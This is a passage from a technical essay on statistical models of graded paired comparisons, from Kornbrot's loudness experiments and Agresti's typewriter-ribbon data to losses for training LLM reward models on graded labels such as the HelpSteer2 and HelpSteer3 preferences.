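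Researchers now use both models to rank chatbots. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) fitted 30 versions of the Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The data covered 129 chatbots and 3,455 pairs of them. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) calls modelling ties explicitly more natural than counting a tie as half a win for each side, and uses Davidson's model. It also warns that a tie parameter does not correct for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which can distort the ranking under either the Davidson or the Bradley-Terry model.

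### Eight tones and two listeners

The loudness data that Nosofsky reanalysed in 1985 came from Kornbrot's *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978). Kornbrot wanted to know whether people choose labels by Luce's rule or by cut-points. She proved that the two accounts are equivalent for two tones and two labels but conflict with three or more, unless the listener can't hear any difference between the tones.

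Her two listeners, both undergraduates, heard one-second tones at eight loudnesses, half a decibel apart, and pressed a key from 1 to 8. A display then showed the right answer and the points earned. In the neutral condition, listeners earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 2 for any mistake. In the biased condition, they lost 9 points for overestimating the loudness and 1 for underestimating it. Each listener made between 2,000 and 3,300 judgements in each condition.

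The payoffs changed how listeners labelled the same tones, as a pure test of response bias requires. The first listener labelled the loudest tone "8" on 41% of trials in the neutral condition and 19% in the biased one.

Kornbrot fitted two competing models, one with cut-points on a scale of loudness and the other the Luce-Shepard response model. To give both 14 free parameters, she assumed that the similarity between two distant tones is the product of the similarities between neighbouring tones from one to the other. Nosofsky later pointed out that this product rule makes similarity fall exponentially with distance, since adding distances multiplies their exponentials. He refitted the Luce-Shepard model with similarity as a Gaussian function of distance. The table gives the *chi-squared* statistic for each fit, which measures the discrepancy between predicted and observed counts. For a correct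 model, it should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent counts minus the number of free parameters.

| Condition and listener | Degrees of freedom | Cut-points (logistic) | Labels, exponential similarity | Labels, Gaussian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, first | 30 | 36.7 | 56.9 | 35.0 |
| Neutral, second | 21 | 29.1 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Biased, first | 23 | 21.9 | 289.0 | 32.4 |
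| Biased, second | 20 | 19.6 | 245.5 | 13.1 |

Kornbrot took the fourth column as strong evidence against the choice model, but the fifth column shows that the poor fit came from the similarity curve. Over the four data sets, the total chi-squared is 107.4 for the Gaussian version and 107.3 for the cut-point model.

The flat stretch of the exponential curve explains the failure. For every tone at least as loud as the second, the exponential version requires the same ratio of "2" answers to "1" answers. Kornbrot's published counts for the biased condition give these ratios:

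| Listener | Tone 1 | Tone 2 | Tone 3 | Tone 4 | Tone 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 11 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.58 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 11 |

The ratio doubles or triples at each step, with no sign of levelling off. The log-odds in these rows fit a straight line well, as Gaussian similarity predicts. In the neutral condition, listeners used "1" for the louder tones less often, so the conflict was harder to see.

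Kornbrot had also tested separate parts of the model, and reported that the fault lay mainly with the biases rather than the similarities. Nosofsky did not explain why changing only the similarities nevertheless repaired the fit. One of Kornbrot's two tests is the product rule. The other is a circle condition like the one Bühlmann and Huber's argument produced for Bradley-Terry. For three tones, the probabilities of answering "2" to tone 1, "3" to tone 2 and "1" to tone 3 must have the same product as the probabilities of answering "3" to tone 1, "2" to tone 3 and "1" to tone 2. This holds for any biases and any similarity curve, provided that similarity is the same in both directions for each pair of tones.

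The counts in Kornbrot's appendix suggest that her summary table swaps the two sets of results. I applied her formulas to the biased condition, using a logarithmic scale where 0 is a perfect fit. The average discrepancy from the product rule is 0.90 for the first listener and 0.92 for the second, compared with 0.45 and 0.20 from the circle condition. The exponential curve therefore fits worse, as Nosofsky's refit suggests. However, the first listener's results deviate from the circle condition in the same direction for all six sets of neighbouring tones, so the biases may contribute to the misfit.

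In Nosofsky's Gaussian fits, the first listener's bias towards label 1 was about equal to the bias towards label 8 in the neutral condition and 53 times as large in the biased one, which is how the model should account for a change in payoffs. But the estimated distance from the softest tone to the loudest also grew, by 25% for the first listener and 18% for the second. If payoffs affect only bias, that distance should not have changed. Practice between the conditions might explain the increase.

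### Asymmetric confusions

Psychologists record the results of identification experiments in a *confusion matrix*, a table that counts how often each stimulus received each response. De Soete (1984), in *On the Validity of Luce's Similarity Choice Model for Confusion Data*, tested the model's assumptions on ten published matrices and found systematic violations of *quasi-symmetry*, the requirement that confusions be symmetric after allowing for response bias. Quasi-symmetry is another name for the circle condition. De Soete concluded that the model does not apply universally.

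Changing the curve can't fix this failure. Any similarity that depends only on distance is symmetric, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

Symmetry matters less for graded comparisons than it may seem to. In an identification task, each stimulus has its own label, so we can ask whether A is mistaken for B as often as B is mistaken for A. A label such as "slightly better" doesn't belong to any one pair of chatbot answers, so there are no such confusions to compare. The graded version of the model therefore depends on the anchors and the Gaussian curve, not on symmetry between stimuli and labels.

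### Which similarity curve?

Like Kornbrot's data from two listeners, the results in Nosofsky (1989), *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, favour the Gaussian curve. Students saw 16 semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line inside them. After seeing each figure for 150 milliseconds, they had to name its size and angle. For the 37 students who answered at least 20% of trials correctly (guessing would give about 6%), and with the same restrictions on the positions of the figures, the best Gaussian version accounted for 96.0% of the variation in the confusions and the best exponential version for 91.2%.

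Shepard also had good evidence for the exponential, and in 1987 he proposed it as a universal law of generalization. Nosofsky (1988) noted that the Gaussian results run counter to this law. Shepard and Kannappan (1990), in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, summarise the reasoning behind it. Someone who learns that one item has a certain consequence assumes that the item belongs to a region of items that share that consequence, but does not know the region's location, size or shape. Averaged over the possible regions, the chance that a second item lies in the same region as the first falls almost exponentially with the distance between them.

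That argument concerns what people infer about things they can tell apart, but Kornbrot's listeners were struggling to tell the tones apart. Nosofsky suggested in 1985 that practice might determine which function fits better, because the exponential had fit better in studies of people still learning the task and the Gaussian in studies of practised observers. The students in his 1989 study had only a few hundred trials of training, but the Gaussian still fit better. By then he was stressing how easily people confuse the items, with the exponential applying to items that are easy to distinguish and the Gaussian to items that are hard to distinguish.

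Close comparisons between two answers resemble the hard case. However, these experiments used tones and figures with correct labels, and no participant had to judge whether "slightly better" was an apt description. For preferences, the exponential's implausible ceiling is the better reason to choose the Gaussian.

### Typewriter ribbons in seven grades

In 1992, Agresti compared both kinds of model directly by fitting them to graded preferences from a 1950s experiment. Thirty secretaries each compared all ten pairs of five typewriter ribbon brands, giving 300 judgements. They answered on a seven-point scale, with strong, moderate and mild preferences for either ribbon and "no preference" in the middle.

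Agresti measured the fit with G², which is twice the gap in log-likelihood between a model and a perfect description of the data. If a model fits, its G² too should be close to the degrees of freedom. There are 53 here, because the ten pairs have six free percentages each and each model uses four free rewards and three numbers for the labels. All three models fit, with a G² of 48.2 for the adjacent-category model, 49.8 for the cumulative logit model and 54.8 for the cumulative probit model. The difference of 1.6 between the first two means that the data are about 2.2 times as probable under the adjacent-category model, which is almost no evidence for preferring it.

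Both logit models also rank the ribbons in the same order, which is 3, 5, 1, 2 and 4 from best to worst. The estimated rewards differ mainly in scale. In that order, they are 0.27, 0.08, 0.04, −0.05 and −0.34 in the adjacent-category model, and roughly three times as large in the cumulative logit model. Even for the most one-sided pair, ribbons 3 and 4, the two models predict nearly the same counts.

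| Preference | Observed | Adjacent-category | Cumulative logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Moderate for 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Mild for 4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| None | 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Mild for 3 | 1 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Moderate for 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Strong for 3 | 12 | 9.7 | 11.6 |

Agresti preferred the adjacent-category model because it is simpler to interpret, and Cattelan repeats the point. If ribbon 3 is 3.4 times as likely as ribbon 4 to receive a mild preference, then it is 3.4², or about 11.5, times as likely to receive a moderate one and 3.4³, or about 39, times as likely to receive a strong one. The cumulative model allows such statements only about groups of labels.

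The secretaries said "moderate" 135 times and "mild" only 52 times. The biases that describe this pattern depend on the units chosen for the anchors and rewards. With anchors at whole numbers from −3 to 3, and a bias of 1 for "no preference", the adjacent-category estimates imply biases of about 1.0 for "mild", 9.9 for "moderate" and 51 for "strong". If the anchors are a third as far apart and the rewards are tripled, biases of 0.6, 1.7 and 0.9 give the same predictions, without the apparent bias toward strong labels.

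Agresti tested the assumption that the anchors are equally spaced by estimating their spacing from the data. With the outer labels fixed at −3 and 3, the estimates put "mild" at 1.93 and "moderate" at 2.32, close together and far from "no preference". For ribbon 3 against ribbon 4, the odds become 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9 instead of 3.4, 11.5 and 39. The evidence for this different spacing is weak, because G² falls by only 2.6 for two additional parameters, and chance would produce an improvement at least that large about a quarter of the time. Three hundred judgements are too few to determine how far "mild" is from "moderate", though they are enough to rank the best and worst ribbons.

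The standard errors also need care, because each secretary judged all ten pairs and one person's answers may not be independent. The individual answers have not survived, so Agresti illustrated the issue with a tasting in which 53 students compared Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-point scale. If we treat all the answers as independent, the adjacent-category model gives a p-value of about 0.02 for differences between the drinks. Allowing for the three answers from each student raises it to about 0.18.

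### Telling the two models apart

With two labels, the model of a choice among labels and the cumulative model both reduce to Bradley-Terry, so no experiment can tell them apart. With more labels, under each model, one quantity shifts by the same amount all along the scale. In the cumulative model, this quantity is the log-odds of an answer above each cut-point, and raising the reward difference from 0 to 1.2 raises it by 1.2 at every cut-point. If the answers instead follow the five-label example with anchors from −2 to 2, the same change raises these log-odds by 3.1, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.1, from the lowest boundary to the highest, so a cumulative model can't fit them with a single shift.

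The models differ most on the rarest answer, "much worse", which falls from 5.4% of answers to 0.3%, whereas the best-fitting cumulative model predicts somewhat more than 0.3%. A few careless clicks would hide the difference. Close pairs don't help to distinguish the models, since both fit them equally well. That requires many judgements of lopsided pairs, and Kornbrot's experiment suggests that even these may not be enough. It collected nearly 9,700 judgements, with payoffs that pushed the answers to one side, and the results did not favour either the cut-point model or the Gaussian choice model.

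Changing the questionnaire is a more promising test. The cumulative model still holds when researchers merge neighbouring labels, but the adjacent-category model does not. If "slightly better" and "much better" become a single "better" in the five-label example, the log-odds of "better" against "about the same" rise by 1.3 as s goes from 0 to 1 and by 1.5 as s goes from 1 to 2, whereas the adjacent-category model requires the two rises to be equal.

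The pattern reverses when a researcher discards every answer except "much". The adjacent-category model then becomes an exact Bradley-Terry model with every reward difference multiplied by four. If the annotators in the study of chatbots with memory had chosen labels according to this model, training only on their "much" answers would have stretched the reward scale evenly, whereas under cut-points the stretching varies slightly from pair to pair.

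The models' predictions differ most visibly when the designers remove a label from the form. Suppose s = 1.2 and they remove "about the same" from the five labels. Under Luce's rule, the ratios between the remaining labels' probabilities stay the same, so "much better" rises from 32% to 40%. If the annotator uses cut-points and leaves the outer two where they were, "much better" stays at 43% and the answers that used to be "about the same" are divided between the two "slightly" labels.

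The second prediction seems more natural, because someone who would have said "about the same" but must now choose a side will probably express only a weak preference. This is the red-bus problem applied to labels, since "about the same" is more like "slightly better" than "much better". Kornbrot made the related objection that nothing in the choice model forces the labels into an order. Gaussian similarity restores the order, because labels with neighbouring anchors suit the same comparisons, but it does not make those labels compete more closely with each other for any one comparison. The adjacent-category formula may therefore describe the answers to a fixed questionnaire very well but still mispredict the answers to a revised one.

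## Training a reward model on graded judgements

Developers often collect graded judgements and then discard the grades. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that annotators for Meta's Llama 3 could label an answer "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". For training, Meta treated the first two labels as the same and dropped every pair with either of the other two. Other methods keep the grades, but they differ in what they assume a label such as "significantly better" implies about the difference in reward between the two answers.

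### Margins, weights and soft labels

Suppose an annotator calls answer A "significantly better" than answer B, and the reward model scores A higher by s = 1. The binary loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31, and it would be the same if she had said "slightly better".

The *margin loss*, which Meta proposed for Llama 2, subtracts a number m from the reward difference:

−log σ(s − m)

Afsharrad and colleagues report that Meta tried margins of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better".

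The *scaled loss* comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and multiplies the whole loss by m:

−m log σ(s)

Here m is 3 for the strongest label, 2 for the next and 1 for "slightly better".

Apple's researchers used *soft labels*, which divide each judgement between the two answers:

−p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s)

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical values of p, from the strongest label to the weakest. Christiano and colleagues count "equal" as half a vote for each clip, which is the same as setting p = 0.5.

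The table shows each loss for two labels and two reward differences. The number in brackets is the push, the rate at which the loss falls as A's lead grows. A negative push draws the two rewards back together.

| Loss | "Significantly better", s = 1 | "Significantly better", s = 4 | "Slightly better", s = 1 | "Slightly better", s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.02) |
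| Margin | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.05 (0.05) |
| Scaled | 0.94 (0.81) | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.31 (0.27) | 0.02 (0.02) |
| Soft labels | 0.36 (0.22) | 0.22 (−0.03) | 0.56 (0.02) | 1.02 (−0.23) |

For "significantly better" at s = 1, the margin and scaled losses both push the rewards apart roughly three times as hard as the binary loss does. At s = 4, the scaled loss barely pushes, while the margin loss still pushes about as hard as the binary loss does at s = 1. Only soft labels can pull the rewards back together, because their loss is lowest where σ(s) = p, a reward difference of 2.94 for "significantly better" and 1.10 for "slightly better".

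The margin loss can be partly interpreted in terms of cut-points. In the cumulative logit model, σ(s − 3) is the probability that the annotator's impression lies above a cut-point at 3. With cut-points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the margin loss is therefore the negative logarithm of the probability of the chosen label or any stronger one. At s = 1 these probabilities are 73%, 50%, 27% and 12%, which add up to 162%, so they cannot be the probabilities of the four labels themselves. The loss also never penalises a reward difference for being too large, even when the label is "slightly better".

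Under the scaled loss, a "significantly better" counts as three judgements that all went the same way. Wang and colleagues compare this to showing the network the strongly judged pairs more often. If one annotator says "significantly better" for A and another says "slightly better" for B, the best-fitting reward difference is log 3, or 1.10. If a pair has only one judgement, the label changes the size of the gradient but doesn't set a target for the reward difference. The weights also distort the scale for an annotator who uses cut-points. With a true difference of s = 1.2, cut-points at ±0.5 and ±1.5, and weights of 2 for "much" and 1 for "slightly", the scaled loss would put the reward difference at about 1.62.

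A soft label treats the grade as a probability, so "significantly better" means that A would win 95% of such comparisons. The repeated judgements in the study of chatbots with memory were much less consistent than that, even when the earlier judgement was "much better", so 0.95 may be far too high for some tasks. Developers usually choose values of p without any repeated judgements to check them against.

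### Ratings and preferences in HelpSteer2

Wang and colleagues used the HelpSteer2 data set to test two of these losses and to compare preferences with ratings of single answers. Annotators first rated each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of six preference labels, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared neither response valid. Wang and colleagues offered no tie option because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences.

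Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues coded the answers as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which those three answers spanned more than two steps. For example, a pair with answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the three most similar answers, −1, 2 and 3, span four steps. They then dropped the 22% of pairs with an average of 0, which left 7,118.

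Annotators could not answer 0, so those within two steps of each other could disagree about the winner only by answering −1 and 1. Such answers average to 0 after rounding, so every pair that remained had a unanimous winner among the answers that counted. Agreement, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 for the raw answers to 0.88. But the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of a reward difference from how often people disagree, and the selection removed most of the disagreements.

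Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must score the better of two answers higher. A model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings by minimising squared error scored 93.0%. The table shows the results for models trained on preferences, either from scratch or starting from the ratings model.

| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
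|---|---|---|
| Binary | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Scaled | 92.7% | 93.7% |

With 2,985 tasks, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point, so the ratings model and the best model trained only on preferences are practically equal. Wang and colleagues conclude that data format matters less than making full use of the data, including the strength of each preference. Their margin loss result complicates this conclusion, because that loss used the same strengths but did no better than the binary loss when the models were trained from scratch.

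Preferences agreed closely with differences in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90, although annotators had just rated both responses and may have tried to match their preferences to those ratings. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still had a consistent preference, which may be why adding preferences to the ratings model helped. When Wang and colleagues instead derived preferences from the ratings, the resulting Bradley-Terry models were comparatively poor.

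The advantage of the scaled loss was hard to detect after the next stage of training. Wang and colleagues adapted the three losses to direct preference optimization. On AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot answers, the binary, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, each with a standard error of about 1.7.

The preference strengths did not give the rewards a meaningful scale either. The best model's rewards for the RewardBench answers ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 after a further adjustment to its weights. The ratings model's scores typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 4 meant "perfectly helpful".

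### Learning the cut-points

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to choose margins, weights and soft labels by hand, and must choose again whenever the labels change. They instead assume that annotators follow the cumulative logit model, and let the training data determine the cut-points. For a label between cut-points c_(k−1) and c_k, the loss is

−log [σ(c_k − s) − σ(c_(k−1) − s)]

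Take the seven HelpSteer2 labels, from −3 to 3, with cut-points at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5. "Slightly better" then covers reward differences from 0.5 to 1.5. At s = 1 its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5), or 24%, and its loss is 1.41. At s = 4 its probability is 5% and its loss is 3.07. Differentiating the loss shows that the push is

σ(c_k − s) + σ(c_(k−1) − s) − 1

which is 0 at s = 1, the middle of the interval, and −0.89 at s = 4. The label therefore sets a target, as a soft label does, but the data decide where the target lies. For "much better", the interval has no upper end. The push is 0.82 at s = 1 and 0.18 at s = 4, and it never becomes negative.

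During training, each judgement adjusts the cut-points as well as the network. Afsharrad and colleagues compute the first positive cut-point as exp(α_1) and each later one by adding exp(α_k) to the one before. Exponentials are always positive, so the cut-points stay in order whatever values the α's take. In the symmetric version, the negative cut-points mirror the positive ones, so seven labels need only three α's. The asymmetric version learns all six cut-points separately.

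A second loss, the *all-threshold loss*, treats the cut-points as separate yes-or-no questions. For each one, it adds −log σ of the distance from s to the cut-point, counted as negative if s is on the wrong side. A prediction that is several labels off is on the wrong side of several cut-points, so its loss is larger. This loss is not derived from a model of how annotators choose. As printed, its formula gives "slightly better" the same loss as "about the same", which is presumably an error in the notation. If the code contained the same error, the results for this loss would understate how well it works.

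Afsharrad and colleagues describe their method as the first principled framework for training reward models on graded preferences. The underlying model is the one that Tutz published in 1986 and Agresti fitted to the typewriter ribbons in 1992. Both estimated the cut-points from the data, and Afsharrad and colleagues cite neither. Chen and colleagues had also applied the three-label version to language models in 2024. Afsharrad and colleagues' newer contribution is to fit the cut-points together with a large neural network and to address a problem that this creates.

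### Scores that grow without limit

Suppose the network has placed every training pair inside the interval for its label. Multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by the same number keeps every pair in its interval but makes the noise relatively smaller. In the example, "slightly better" has a probability of 24% at s = 1. Doubling everything puts s = 2 between cut-points at 1 and 3 and raises the probability to 46%. Multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 99%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when every pair is in its interval, the loss falls towards zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best.

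Scaling up the rewards and cut-points raises the loss on a misplaced pair. If the annotator had said "much better" at s = 1, multiplying both by ten would put s = 10 below a cut-point of 25 and raise the loss from 1.7 to 15. A few such pairs are enough to stop the growth, so the theorem concerns a network that fits its training data perfectly, as does the similar result for the Bradley-Terry model. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained on HelpSteer3 without any remedy, the cut-points and rewards kept growing throughout training.

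Afsharrad and colleagues remedy this by adding a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared cut-points. Values of λ between 0.1 and 5 worked best. The cut-points settled quickly with λ = 1 but moved in sudden jumps with λ = 0.1. The researchers excluded versions of the model saved during a jump.

The penalty constrains the rewards only indirectly. For a pair labelled "slightly better", s has to stay near that label's interval, but for "much better" the loss keeps falling as s grows, even if the cut-points are fixed. So the penalty does not guarantee a finite solution, contrary to the paper's claim, although the rewards did settle in practice. The penalty also makes the size of the rewards depend on the developer's choice of λ, whereas in the statistical model the noise sets the unit of reward. A larger λ pulls the cut-points towards zero, and the rewards with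 them.

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the symmetric version with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on RewardBench. The symmetric version made 282 errors, and the Bradley-Terry model made 433. The average error, the amount by which a worse answer outscored a better one, was 87% smaller in the symmetric version (0.50 instead of 3.83), and they conclude that its remaining errors are low-confidence. The lower number of errors is better evidence of an improvement, because dividing every reward of the Bradley-Terry model by eight would also reduce its average error to about 0.5, without changing any ranking.

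### The tests on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

For their main experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and on its successor, HelpSteer3. They tested each resulting reward model on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. They compared six methods in each of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. The table shows how often each method had the best average score and its mean over all 12 combinations.

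| Method | Best average score | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut-points, symmetric | 7 of 12 | 71.1% |
| Scaled loss | 2 of 12 | 69.4% |
| Margin loss | 1 of 12 | 69.1% |
| All-threshold loss | 1 of 12 | 68.0% |
| Learned cut-points, asymmetric | 0 of 12 | 67.6% |
| Soft labels | 1 of 12 | 66.8% |

The symmetric version did best overall, but its margin varied widely. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it beat the best of the three older losses by 4.1 points on RewardBench. With Zephyr trained on the same data, it scored 3.9 points below soft labels. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could account for many of the smaller differences. The main comparison also leaves out the binary loss, so it doesn't measure how much the grades contributed.

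The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in 10 of the 12 comparisons, which Afsharrad and colleagues take as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. The HelpSteer2 labels are slightly lopsided. Annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, though Response 2 may have been better more often. Three additional cut-points should hardly affect a network with billions of parameters, so the average gap of 3.5 points is more likely due to difficulties in training than to anything about the annotators.

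Learned cut-points can also predict the label itself. On the HelpSteer3 validation data, the paper reports about 55% exact predictions and 85% within one label. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one label 72.5% of the time.

The HelpSteer2 figures are easier to judge, because Wang and colleagues published the distribution of the dataset's labels. About 22% are 0 and another 33% are −1 or 1. A program that always answered 0 would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one label about 55%. The trained model clearly does better than that, but much worse than it did on its training data, where it was exactly right 60.2% of the time.

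Afsharrad and colleagues used 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of the data set before Wang and colleagues removed the pairs labelled 0. Their middle interval therefore describes pairs on which annotators had slight preferences in opposite directions, although the model reserves that interval for answers of about equal quality. Even if the cumulative model holds for each annotator, it may not hold for rounded averages of three selected judgements.

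Afsharrad and colleagues also tested training a reward model with an older loss and fitting the cut-points afterwards. The share of exact predictions fell to between 10.9% and 16.1%, and the average error rose from 1.06 labels to between 1.7 and 2.7, which is worse than the error of about 1.4 from always answering 0. This is probably because they fitted the cut-points to the networks' training pairs, where reward differences tend to be larger than on new pairs. Fitting the cut-points to new pairs would be a fairer test of the two-step method.

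### Noise in the labels

In two further tests, Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 training labels. In the first, they moved each of these labels one step up or down with equal probability. In the second, they replaced each with one of the seven labels chosen at random. The table gives the symmetric version's average RewardBench score, which was 84.3% without added noise.

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
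|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

The model tolerated the first kind of noise well, but that noise never reverses a preference. A "slightly better" can become "better" or 0, but not "slightly worse". Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and say the learned cut-points absorb it. But it moves labels up and down equally often, so there is no consistent bias for the cut-points to absorb. An annotator who always exaggerated by one step would test that explanation better.

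Random replacement is more harmful because three of the seven labels favour the wrong answer. Replacing half the labels reverses about 21% of the original preferences and lowers the score by 8.6 points. Afsharrad and colleagues did not run the other losses on the corrupted labels, so these tests don't show whether learned cut-points make a reward model more robust than a margin or a binary loss would.

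The first column of the table also suggests how much a score can vary by chance. The score was 3.8 points higher with all the labels corrupted than with 75% corrupted, although the extra corruption should not help. Many of the differences between methods in the main experiment are smaller than that.

### When the average label equals the choice probability

Liu and colleagues give each label a number from 0 to 1, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for five labels. They justify these soft labels on the condition that, for every pair of answers, the average label over the whole population of annotators equals the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first answer. This condition does not involve cut-points. It is true by definition when the only labels are 0 and 1, but with more labels it requires that the finer scale does not bias the average.

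For example, suppose 80% of people prefer A. If the labels "worse", "same" and "better" are scored 0, 0.5 and 1, the condition holds when 60% of annotators say "better" and 40% say "same", since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues prove that suitable label frequencies always exist if the scale runs from 0 to 1, and that all suitable frequencies are mixtures of two-label patterns like this one.

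They then prove that, given unlimited data, graded labels lead to the same rewards as binary ones, because the soft-label loss is linear in the label and so only the average label affects its expected value. With limited data, graded labels have an advantage because they are less noisy. In the example, the variance is 0.16 with binary labels and 0.06 with the three-label pattern. With five labels, 80% of annotators could choose 0.75 and 20% could choose 1, for a variance of 0.01. Liu and colleagues measure the advantage using *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well a class of models can fit random noise and so how badly it may overfit. They prove that it is never higher with graded labels than with binary ones, if both satisfy the condition.

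They call the condition "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's 1907 report on a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Everyone in the competition guessed in pounds, but "slightly better" has no shared unit, and the researcher assigns it the number 0.75.

Real labels violate the condition whenever a preference is weak but widely shared. If two answers are identical except that one contains a typo, nearly everyone will call the other "slightly better". The average label will be about 0.75, even though the probability of choosing the better answer is close to 1. Training on soft labels would give a reward difference of 1.10 no matter how many people agreed.

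Annotators who use cut-points also violate this condition. With scores from 0 to 1, the average label under the cumulative logit model is a weighted average of the curves σ(s − c_k), one for each cut-point. Averaging curves with different centres gives a flatter curve than σ(s), so the condition can hold for every s only if all the cut-points are at zero, which leaves just two labels. For a reward difference of 1.2, the true choice probability is 77%, but the average label is 0.72 for the first annotator in the earlier table of cut-points, 0.66 for the cautious one and 0.75 for the bold one. Training on their soft labels would give reward differences of 0.94, 0.66 and 1.12. The order of the answers would stay the same if every pair had the same kind of annotator. But if cautious annotators judged some pairs and bold ones others, differences in their styles would appear in the rewards as differences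 in quality.

Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the first answer. This gives the label a numerical meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own, and they may not do this accurately.

The experiments test the consequences of the condition, but not whether it holds. Liu and colleagues used a large published reward model to calculate a choice probability for each pair, then generated labels that satisfied the condition. The table shows the RewardBench accuracy, averaged over five runs, of two small models trained on these labels.

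| Training labels | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two labels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three labels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five labels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle label. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, each model's scores were all within a point of one another.

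A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Liu and colleagues say in the abstract of the 2025 conference version that a certain proportion of ties improves learning, but the RewardBench results are less clear. The Llama model scored 76.6% without ties and between 75.5% and 77.5% with a quarter to three quarters of the pairs tied. The Gemma model gained 1.7 points with a quarter tied but lost up to 0.8 points with larger shares.

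Liu and colleagues reject the Rao-Kupper model for this purpose because its threshold has to be tuned, and five labels would require several thresholds. That objection is much weaker now that Afsharrad and colleagues have learned three or six cut-points during ordinary training. Liu and colleagues also argue that a reward model only has to guide further training and doesn't need to predict ties. This is true, but a mistaken assumption about how annotators use a label can still distort the rewards.

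### A distribution of scores for each answer

All the methods so far give an answer a single reward. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability for every score from 1 to 9. These come from the probabilities the language model assigns to the digits "1" to "9" as its next token, so the model needs no new output layer. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the probability that a score drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If A is equally likely to score 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to score 6 or 7, A beats B with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 75%.

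This is Thurstone's idea with a different spread of impressions for each answer, so in principle it removes the assumption that every pair has the same amount of noise. But a single comparison contains little information about the spread. The loss is zero if the model puts all its probability on a score of 6 for the winner and 5 for the loser, and it is also zero if the model puts it all on 9 and 1. A useful estimate of uncertainty has to come from patterns across many similar answers.

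The second stage of training uses graded labels, which describe individual answers instead of pairs. Annotators mark each answer as good, normal or bad, and training encourages scores of 7 to 9, 4 to 6 or 1 to 3 respectively. Restricting the scores to these ranges would remove the incentive to separate a good answer further from a bad one, so the method widens the rewarded region to restore that incentive.

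When the researchers replaced their loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter network, accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.1 points across their benchmarks. The quality labels had mixed effects. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on a test of factual and mathematical correctness from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers suspect errors in these labels, which an AI system wrote and people only lightly corrected.

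On role-playing conversations, for which people had labelled quality in more detail, the full method ranked 72.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.0% for a Bradley-Terry model with a margin and 70.4% for one without. When the researchers added general preference data, the full method reached 75.8%, the margin model 75.3%, and the distribution model without quality labels 74.4%. A simple margin therefore provided much of the benefit on this task.

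### Strength from indirect signals

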